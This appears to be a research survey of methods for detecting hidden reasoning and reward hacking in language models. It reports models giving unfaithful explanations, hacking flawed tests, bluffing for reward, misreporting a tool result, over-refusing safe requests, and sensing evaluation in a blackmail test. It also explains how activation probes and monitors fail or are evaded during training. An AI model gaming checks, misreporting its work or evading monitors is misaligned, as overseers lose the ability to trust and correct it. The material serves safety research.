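Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject fictional applicants for a $5,000 loan. Each description gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, regardless of their other attributes. The reward depended on the recommendation and the format, so it did not encourage the model to hide its reasons.

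The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations matched the rule about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, about as often as before training (42.8%), usually when summarising the application.

One pair of applications differed only in nationality. Both applicants were 65-year-old men whose expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model recommended approving the Canadian's application, describing the deficit as a minor concern, but recommended rejecting the American's, citing the risk of financial strain. Either explanation might convince a reader who saw only one, but comparing them shows that the deficit did not decide the outcome.

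The researchers then trained models on rules based on other attributes, including gender, age, education and occupation. The models learned almost all of these rules but seldom gave the deciding attribute as a reason. After training on the gender rule, they mentioned the applicant's gender in about 98% of responses, up from 75% before training, but usually did not present it as a factor in the decision.

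Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, which may explain why the reasoning changed so little. If the model never gives nationality as a reason before training, no such response can earn a reward. The results for the other rules fit this explanation. The model cited the attribute somewhat more often after training if responses that used it had tended to be correct beforehand, and less often if they had tended to be wrong. The original model had also been trained as a chat assistant, which may have made it reluctant to cite protected attributes such as nationality.

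An explanation can also be unfaithful if it names the deciding factor but misrepresents how the model used it. Under one rule, the model had to approve applicants who spent more than they earned. It often discussed the balance of income and expenses, so the language model judging the responses counted the factor as acknowledged. But the model deciding on the loans argued that a surplus of $90 was too small to support a loan, while a deficit of $940 was insignificant.

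The researchers also tested whether the recommendation depended on the written reasoning. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and had the model give a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the written reasoning even when it conflicted with the rule.

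A commenter objected that the model might have decided before writing, then used its text as a convenient record of the decision. Another noted that the reasoning often ended by nearly stating the recommendation, for example that the applicant was likely to repay on time. In response, one of the researchers let the model add to its reasoning before answering, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, 37% stayed the same. There were only two possible recommendations, so most of the others must have switched to fit the new nationality. Nationality apparently kept influencing the model as it wrote, and the text passed that influence on to the recommendation without mentioning it.

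This is clear evidence that the model's explanations were unfaithful, but it does not show that the model gave answers that contradicted its own estimate. Training may have changed how the model assessed applicants, and nobody measured that assessment separately.

It can also help a text monitor to compare several responses, as with the two 65-year-olds. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a set of 517 coding transcripts for testing whether language models can spot reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks when it could compare transcripts and 45% when it saw each one alone.

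### Detecting shortcuts from early answers

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for reward hacking that the written reasoning does not reveal. Their method, TRACE, relies on the idea that a model exploits a loophole because this is easier than solving the problem. A model that is hacking should therefore be able to earn the reward after only a little of its reasoning. The method builds on forced answering and has three steps:

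1. Force answers at several points in the written reasoning, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. For maths, sample five answers at each point.
2. Calculate the average reward at each point.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

The TRACE score is the area under this curve, and is separate from the AUC used to rate detectors elsewhere in this text. Suppose the researchers force the model to answer after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. A model that works through the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 0.95. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the average score of the model before reinforcement learning.

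The team trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with four loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | The checker accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt includes a solution and tells the model not to use it | The checker accepts any program containing the keyword "else" |

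They identified the hacked responses with counterfactual tests. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For loopholes in the reward, they rescored the response with a corrected checker.

In one maths problem, a horse earned carrots for jumping around a chessboard, and the answer, 0, was given in the problem's number. The model calculated that the horse would be left with 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0. The argument is visibly bad, but the text does not show where the 0 came from.

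The team compared TRACE with text monitors, which were Qwen2.5-72B for maths and Qwen2.5-32B for code. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of hacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a small model trained with loopholes in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on maths, and the monitor reached about 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only some of the maths training data had a loophole.

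When the checker accepted negative numbers, some models solved the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. The text monitors did especially badly on these cases. But a reader should notice if the reasoning reaches 22 and the final answer is −22, so these failures partly reflect weak monitors.

TRACE can also help developers find a loophole they do not know about. The team sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the loophole, which was that the problem number contained the answer. When the team sorted the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

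An early correct answer can also mean the question is easy. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often had its answer to MMLU questions from the start of its reasoning, even though there was no loophole to exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE suits problems that require written reasoning, and that models can guess the answers to closed-ended questions. Their main safeguard is to compare a model's score with the original model's. The scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat or fell, so ordinary improvement at maths was not mistaken for hacking. However, if the original model already exploits a loophole, the threshold will be too high.

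A high TRACE score shows that the model did not need the later reasoning to earn the reward, but it does not show where the answer came from. The counterfactual tests with wrong hints are stronger evidence of a mismatch because they show that the answer depended on the hint.

Some shortcuts are too complicated for a model to use without writing them out. When the team replaced a hint such as "12" with "3×3+3", or with longer calculations, the 72B monitor became better at detecting when the model used it. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading a frontier model's written reasoning could reveal reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively than reading only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was good enough to do this monitoring. Models are therefore most likely to use a shortcut without mentioning it when the loophole is simple, as in the loan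 study.

### Reading reward hacking from activations

TRACE uses a model's early answers to infer whether it took a shortcut. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for signs of reward hacking in a model's activations while it writes. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They trained the "hack" version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game how they are scored, and the control version on ordinary instructions.

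The researchers used sparse autoencoders to convert activations from the last four layers into features, then trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell the two versions apart. Each classifier gives every token a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities across tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

They then tested the monitor on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. The monitor had not been trained on these versions. They used GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as the ground truth. The table gives F1 scores for answers without written reasoning.

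| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and late in Qwen's. In Falcon's, it rose late when the training data contained few reward hacks and was more even when the data contained many.

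Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that activations can often reveal reward hacking even when the output looks harmless. Their test can't establish this, because GPT-4o labels responses as hacks by reading the output. If the activation monitor correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o had missed, the flag would count as a false alarm. The results show that activations can predict how a reader would judge the finished answer, which is useful for stopping a response early, but they don't show a mismatch between the text and the computation.

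In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty, which is that the training labels record which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response hacked the reward. The classifier could therefore have learned other effects of the two datasets, such as differences in style.

Jiang and colleagues labelled behaviour instead. They collected 173,561 coding attempts from a single model, Qwen3-8B, and had GPT-5.4 identify shortcuts, such as changing a test or writing the expected output directly into the program. A shortcut counted even if it didn't make the tests pass. The main measure compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so a detector could not score well by identifying which problems were hard. A detector combining activation probes with simple features of the final files reached an average AUC of 0.997.

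This is a much better test of detection, but it involves little concealment. The prompts permitted shortcuts, and one told the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 could also identify the cheating from the final code, so the output did not hide what the detector found.

### Whether a model knows that its solution is wrong

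In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closer to comparing a rewarded answer with the model's own assessment of it. They trained seven models on programming problems whose tests could be passed without a correct solution, and studied Qwen2.5-Coder-14B most closely. One trick was to return an object defined as equal to everything, so that every comparison with the correct output succeeded.

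During training, the share of flawed tests the model passed rose to 0.86, while the share it passed on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. At several points, the researchers showed the model a solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what weakness it could exploit. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the flawed tests' results, and finally at explaining exploits. All three abilities improved before hacking became frequent.

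The model's written reasoning on one sorting problem changed along with its behaviour. At step 40, the model used the always-equal object and seemed to think this was a valid solution. At step 80, it was unsure. At step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, so it would submit it. By then the submitted code conflicted with the model's own assessment, and the written reasoning was a better guide to that assessment than the code.

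Overall, direct questions revealed more knowledge of the exploits than the written reasoning did. The model may have left out something it was using, or the questions may have prompted it to work out something it had not considered while solving the problem.

Beigi and colleagues looked for this knowledge in the activations and found directions that separated strong from weak answers to each of the three questions. When they removed these directions, the model hacked less and kept most of its coding ability. This suggests that the model uses some of the same information when it hacks, although the directions came from prompts in which it was assessing a finished solution. The experiment doesn't show that the model was hiding anything in a particular response. To show that, researchers would need to repeat the intervention on responses that exploit the tests without saying so, and check whether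 the exploit disappears.

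## Whether probes still read a model after reinforcement learning

Researchers fit a probe to the activations of one version of a model. Further training changes those activations, so a score that meant "true" before training may not mean it afterwards. This matters most under reward pressure, because researchers want to check the version that training has changed. They can use the original probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or fit it again on the trained model (a refitted probe), and the two can give sharply different results.

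In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes on models that had learned to give a false answer because they were rewarded for it. The reward is simple enough that one can calculate in advance when a model will learn to do this.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program can check the counterexample by running the function on it. The model can also answer CORRECT, but tests can't prove that a function has no errors.

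The reward is b for CORRECT, whether or not the program is correct, r for BUGGY with a valid counterexample, and zero for BUGGY with an invalid one. On a buggy program, bluffing with CORRECT therefore always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only when the counterexample is valid, which happens at a rate p.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of n answers. It makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if its reward is below. If k of the answers bluff and the others attempt a counterexample, the expected average is

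(k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n

Subtracting this average from b gives the expected advantage of a bluff, and subtracting it from pr gives the expected advantage of an attempt:

- Bluff: ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)
- Attempt: (k / n) × (pr − b)

The mix of answers affects the size of the advantages but not their sign. Attempts gain whenever pr is larger than b, so honesty should survive when pr/b > 1.

One of the tested models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. Let b be 1, and take a group with four bluffs and four attempts:

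- If r = 1.2, an attempt earns 0.735 × 1.2 = 0.882 on average. The group's average is 0.941, so bluffs are 0.059 above it and attempts 0.059 below. Bluffing spreads.
- If r = 1.5, an attempt earns 1.103. The group's average is 1.051, so attempts are 0.051 above it and bluffs 0.051 below. Honesty should survive.

The break-even value of r is 1/0.735, or about 1.36.

The researchers tested the rule in seven conditions, which covered two code models, a logic task and school maths problems where the model could answer "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and in two conditions some runs slightly below 1 also survived. The evidence near the threshold is thin for code, since the highest ratio at which both code models collapsed was 0.95 and the lowest at which both survived was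 2.0.

The rule also assumes a version of GRPO that, unlike the standard version, does not divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would move the threshold to about r = b on one of their models, but they did not train a model with the standard version.

### Why honesty dips and recovers

The simple rule accounts only for buggy programs. On a correct program, CORRECT is the right answer and BUGGY gets no reward, so training on correct programs makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT. Part of this effect carries over to buggy programs.

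Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a certain program. The program's push on the verdict is proportional to h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when the model is evenly divided and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. Let Wₜ be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and Wₒ the sum over the correct ones. The number s measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs. A training step makes the model more honest, on average, if

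Wₜ(p̃r − b) − sWₒb > 0

where p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Dividing by Wₜb gives

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sWₒ/Wₜ

For the Qwen coder, p̃ was 0.67, s was 0.89 and Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04, so 1 + κ was about 1.9. With r = 1.5 and b = 1, the left side is only 1.0, so honesty would fall at first, even though the simple rule predicts that it survives. As the model settles on CORRECT for the correct programs, Wₒ shrinks, and so does κ. Honesty can then recover if the model still makes some attempts.

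The table shows four of the coder's runs. Before reinforcement learning, it identified 66% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones.

| pr/b | Buggy programs identified, step 10 | Buggy programs identified, step 100 | Correct programs identified, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the model identified no buggy programs by step 30 and was still recovering when training ended. When the researchers repeated this run without correct programs, which makes κ zero, the dip disappeared and the model identified 92% of buggy programs at step 10. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy. The run at 3.00 had a milder form of the same problem. Rewarding the model too heavily for finding bugs also produces false verdicts, so the share of bugs identified is not enough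 to measure honesty.

The success rate can also change during training, which is the race in the paper's title. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this mainly on the logic task, where a model reads facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. They gave a reward of b for answering DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so that this answer had the same role as CORRECT. To earn r for answering UNDERIVABLE, the model had to list everything that does follow, and a program checked the list.

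With pr/b at 0.95, bluffing had the higher expected reward at first, and honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs. But the success rate of the model's attempts also rose, from 0.77 to about 0.87, which moved the ratio above 1, and the runs ended 68 to 85% honest. In a control, the researchers rewarded UNDERIVABLE at random, with probability 0.77, whether or not the list was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving, and honesty collapsed in all four control runs.

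The coder with r = 1.2 could recover in the same way only if its success rate passed 1/1.2, or about 0.83, before its attempts died out. Neither of its runs, at 0.80 and 0.95, did so.

### A frozen probe in ten collapsed models

A collapsed logic model answers DERIVABLE to nearly every problem. It may have lost the ability to tell the problems apart, or it may be bluffing, meaning that it still distinguishes them but gives the rewarded answer anyway.

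To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning to tell derivable problems from underivable ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They had made each underivable problem by changing one term in one rule of a derivable problem, so the probe could not rely on problem length or the number of rules. The probe classified 99% of held-out problems correctly. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models that they had trained from this starting point.

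The frozen probe's AUC was 0.92 to 0.99, so it still scored most derivable problems above most underivable ones. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55 to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable.

Both results can hold because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives each problem a score, and anything above 0 counts as derivable. In models that stayed honest, underivable problems averaged between −9 and −18. In the collapsed models, they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27. Suppose two underivable problems score 6 and 10, and two derivable ones score 22 and 26. Both derivable problems score higher than both underivable ones, so the AUC is 1, but all four scores are above 0, so the probe classifies every problem as derivable. A cutoff of 16 would correctly separate them.

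Choosing that new cutoff requires labelled examples from the trained model. Without them, a researcher who compared the collapsed models' claims with the frozen probe's original verdicts would have found no mismatch on most of the false claims.

The table compares frozen and refitted probes in five of the trained models. "Random pay" marks the control in which reward did not depend on whether an attempt was valid.

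| Training | Honest verdicts | Refitted probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pr/b = 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| pr/b = 0.95, random pay | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| pr/b = 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| pr/b = 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| pr/b = 3.00 | 100% | 99.2% to 99.6% | 99.2% to 99.6% | 1.000 |

The result in the third row is more encouraging than those for the collapsed models. The model in that row gave the false verdict on 65% of underivable problems, but the frozen probe, with its original cutoff, misclassified at most about 26% of those problems. The probe would therefore have exposed many of the bluffs while the collapse was still partial.

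Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. They have good evidence that the models' activations still distinguish derivable from underivable problems along a direction that existed before training, but weaker evidence about what that direction represents. The original model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of underivable problems, so this probe, like those of Joswin and colleagues, may partly detect the upcoming answer. That would explain why the probe's scores moved towards DERIVABLE when the models' answers did.

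The surviving order can't come from the final answers, which were nearly all the same, but it could reflect how strongly the model favours DERIVABLE on each problem. Nobody intervened on the probe's direction, so the experiment does not show whether the collapsed models use the distinction when they answer. The probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model and one artificial task. On a harder version of that task, the original probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95.

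### Drift and rotation

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models in a coding environment where the models learned to write expected test results directly into their programs. The models' representations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the reward included a penalty from a deception detector, so drift is poor evidence that a model has adapted to a detector.

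In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how far a probe's direction can turn by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school maths. Nabi fitted a probe on each version to distinguish 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions, then calculated the cosine between the probes' directions at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.445 across layers, an angle of about 64 degrees, and its lowest value was 0.17. The probe refitted on the GRPO version still had an AUC of 1.00.

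This comparison shows that the best direction changed, but not that the original probe would have failed, since Nabi did not apply it to the trained model. A probe can tolerate a lot of rotation if the groups are far enough apart. Suppose they are 6 standard deviations apart along the new direction, with normally distributed scores and the same spread in every direction. Along the old direction, they are 6 × 0.445 = 2.67 standard deviations apart, and the frozen probe's AUC is

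Φ(2.67 / √2) ≈ 0.97

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The cutoff could still fail, because both groups may have shifted along the old direction as well.

Some of the measured rotation may also arise because several directions can perfectly separate two very different groups, and a probe can find any of them. The groups here differed so much that a classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.99. Even in the original model, directions found by two methods had an average cosine similarity of only 0.85. But the activations themselves clearly changed. At the last layer, the cosine similarity between activations for the same prompt before and after training averaged 0.49.

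Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, provide more direct evidence in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Mistral-7B to give fewer harmful answers. The direction that separated harmful from safe answers turned by about 50 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 in the original model to 0.84. A frozen probe can therefore still work after a large rotation, though the rotation is a reason to test it again.

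Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original probe they keep. A researcher can reuse the probe, refit a linear probe at the same layer, fit a nonlinear one there, read another layer, or use another model to judge the text. This order is useful because success at a later level does not show that an earlier one works. If only a refitted probe works, the information is still in the activations, but anyone who relied on the original probe before the refit was misled.

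Refitting also has a practical weakness, because it requires new examples with reliable labels, and these may be hardest to get for the behaviour a researcher is worried about. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes refitted on the coding task still separated hacked from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. Labels from an easier, unrelated kind of deception may therefore be a poor substitute.

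### Reliance and expression

Fel and colleagues also used internal directions to control what models learn. They distinguished between expressing a concept, meaning that it appears in a model's output or activations, and relying on it, meaning that it influences a decision. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but should not use it to score the applicant. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, without expressing harmful content in its reply.

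A test on image models shows that a model can rely less on information it still contains. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of birds whose type always matched the background, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The classifier learned to use the background, and its accuracy on the worst group of mismatched pictures was 51.6%. Penalising this reliance raised that accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. The original direction still detected the background almost perfectly under some penalties, but fell to about chance under those that gave the highest accuracy.

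The sycophancy experiment used OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on a fixed set of reply pairs to favour the preferred reply in each. The researchers measured how often the model changed its answer to a factual question after the user told it to acknowledge its mistake.

The cause is hard to find in the training data. A language model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than preferred. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. The likely cause is a difference between the models that wrote the replies. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote most of the preferred replies, a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected replies, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. DPO may teach this overall difference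 even if each reply looks neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies one at a time, so they could have missed it.

Fel and colleagues therefore changed the training objective and kept the data. Let z be the model's activation vector, v the direction for sycophancy, and s the strength of the model's preference for one reply over the other. Their most successful measure of reliance was

ν = (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v)

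The first factor is how much the preference would change per unit the activations moved along v. The second is how far they already lie along v. If one unit of movement changes the preference by 0.2 and the activations lie 3 units along v, ν is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the preference does not depend on v at all, ν is 0, however strongly the activations indicate sycophancy. The researchers added the average of ν², multiplied by a chosen strength, to the training loss.

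With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B with penalties of similar strength, but several other measures of reliance did not work. The test counts every change of answer against the model, so a model that never corrected its mistakes would also score well.

A refitted linear probe detected sycophancy perfectly throughout training, so the activations still encoded it, and a loss of that encoding cannot explain a low value of ν. The original direction's AUC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931.

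### Gradients through the probe's score

Fel and colleagues computed a score from the model's internal activations and subtracted it from the reward. They gave Qwen3.5-9B puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target, and told it not to open a file that contained the target. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the score subtracted, it almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

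The change carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models had not trained on chess. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes. The rate rose to 99% after ordinary GRPO on the number puzzles, but was at most 0.4% after GRPO with the score subtracted.

The researchers compared two ways of using the score. One treated it as a fixed number, so that training changed only which responses the model tended to write. The other let gradients pass through the score, so that training directly changed the activations for a given response. Both stopped the model from opening the file. When gradients passed through the score, the frozen probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, little better than guessing. When the score was treated as a fixed number, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.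 Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

These tests used text written by the original model, so only the activations could differ between models. They don't show how well the probes would detect forbidden actions in the trained models' own responses, where such actions had become rare.

Training against harmful answers gave the same contrast in Mistral-7B and in a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. The probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when gradients passed through it, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when it only supplied a reward. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, its AUC in Mistral was 0.30, so the frozen probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones.

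This is a worse failure than the one in the collapsed logic models, because changing the cutoff cannot correct the order of the scores. Refitted linear probes still had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 in that Mistral model. Each setting in the harmfulness experiments was run only once, but the effect went in the same direction in both models and in the number puzzles.

A model can behave badly even when the probe is reliable. The reward that reduced harmful answers most also made the models refuse 14 to 20% of safe requests, and after longer training their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. These answers also scored low on harmfulness.

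### When training with a detector produces honest models

Training with a detector can produce a model that still deceives people but that the detector no longer flags. Several studies have looked for conditions under which this training produces an honest model instead.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. They built 65,000 examples in which a system prompt gave some facts, a user asked about them, and one of two replies contradicted the facts. They fitted a linear detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of the examples. They then simulated people choosing between the replies, who valued a true reply at 1, a lie the detector missed at 2, and a lie it caught at −1. These values represent people who prefer a pleasing lie unless they are warned about it.

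If the detector catches a lie with probability t, the lie's average value is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is below the value of the truth once t exceeds one third. But when Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, the models were mostly honest only if the detector had caught more than about three quarters of lies in the original data. A developer therefore can't rely on the detection rate measured before training to hold afterwards, and needs a wide margin.

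The model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its replies when the detector caught 95% of the lies. DPO depended less on the detector's accuracy, and the model trained with it lied in 15% of its replies when the detector caught 82% of the lies. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since GRPO scores new replies that the model writes during training, while DPO uses a fixed set.

The other important condition was a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO's objective in this study was

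J = R − βD

where R is the reward, D is the KL divergence between the trained model's replies and the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of deceptive replies fell towards zero as β increased. With one that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their coding environment, where a strong enough KL penalty combined with a strong enough detector penalty could produce honest models.

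Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, training the model on fixed examples, strongly penalizing departures from a trusted honest model, and using a separate monitor that plays no part in training. According to Goodfire's results, developers who want to keep using the original probe also need to prevent gradients from passing through its score.

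The two sets of results test different risks. Cundy and Gleave's detector always used the original model's activations, even when it judged replies from the trained model, so drift in the trained model could not affect it. Their experiment therefore shows whether a model learns to write honest replies, not whether a frozen probe still works on the trained model's activations. Using a fixed copy of the original model avoids drift, but the copy receives only the text of a reply, so it can't detect a judgment that the trained model holds but leaves out.

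These conditions may also be impractical for the most capable models. Staying close to the starting model is an advantage with Llama because its developers had already trained it to be honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β, and that a larger model may need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses.

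## Translating activations into written descriptions

A probe detects only what researchers have labelled, so they must suspect an influence before they can look for it. A user's opinion is an obvious influence to check for, but others are harder to guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers had a second model describe the activations in words. In one conversation, the word "vodka" in the prompt might have explained the Russian reply, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training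 examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the data.

A written description of activations can cover any topic, so it can raise possibilities that nobody would have thought to train a probe for, such as the model taking an English-speaking user to be Russian. A probe only gives a score for one label.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one for each of four models. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, they add the inserted vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

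h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the vector they add always has the same length as the activation it joins.

The model that describes activations is trained to produce known answers. Its training set of about a million examples covered three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions that classify a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. All the activations came from ordinary models.

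The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, versions of Gemma-2-9B gave clues to a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% to the earlier method's 52%. Methods that only prompt the model remained competitive, though the oracles matched or beat the best of them on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

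### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle still needs a question, and its training needs known answers. A natural language autoencoder needs neither. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two vectors:

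L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, where a description gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's vector is to the original.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, h̄, and the vectors rebuilt from the descriptions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the rebuilt vectors are no more accurate than using h̄ every time.

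Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about", and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. A penalty for departing from the initial writing style helped keep the descriptions readable.

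### What Anthropic found in its own models

In one case, what a model reported didn't match how it got its answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

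The team also looked for unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In one safety test, Opus learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, which it could have used for blackmail. It declined. In one response, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

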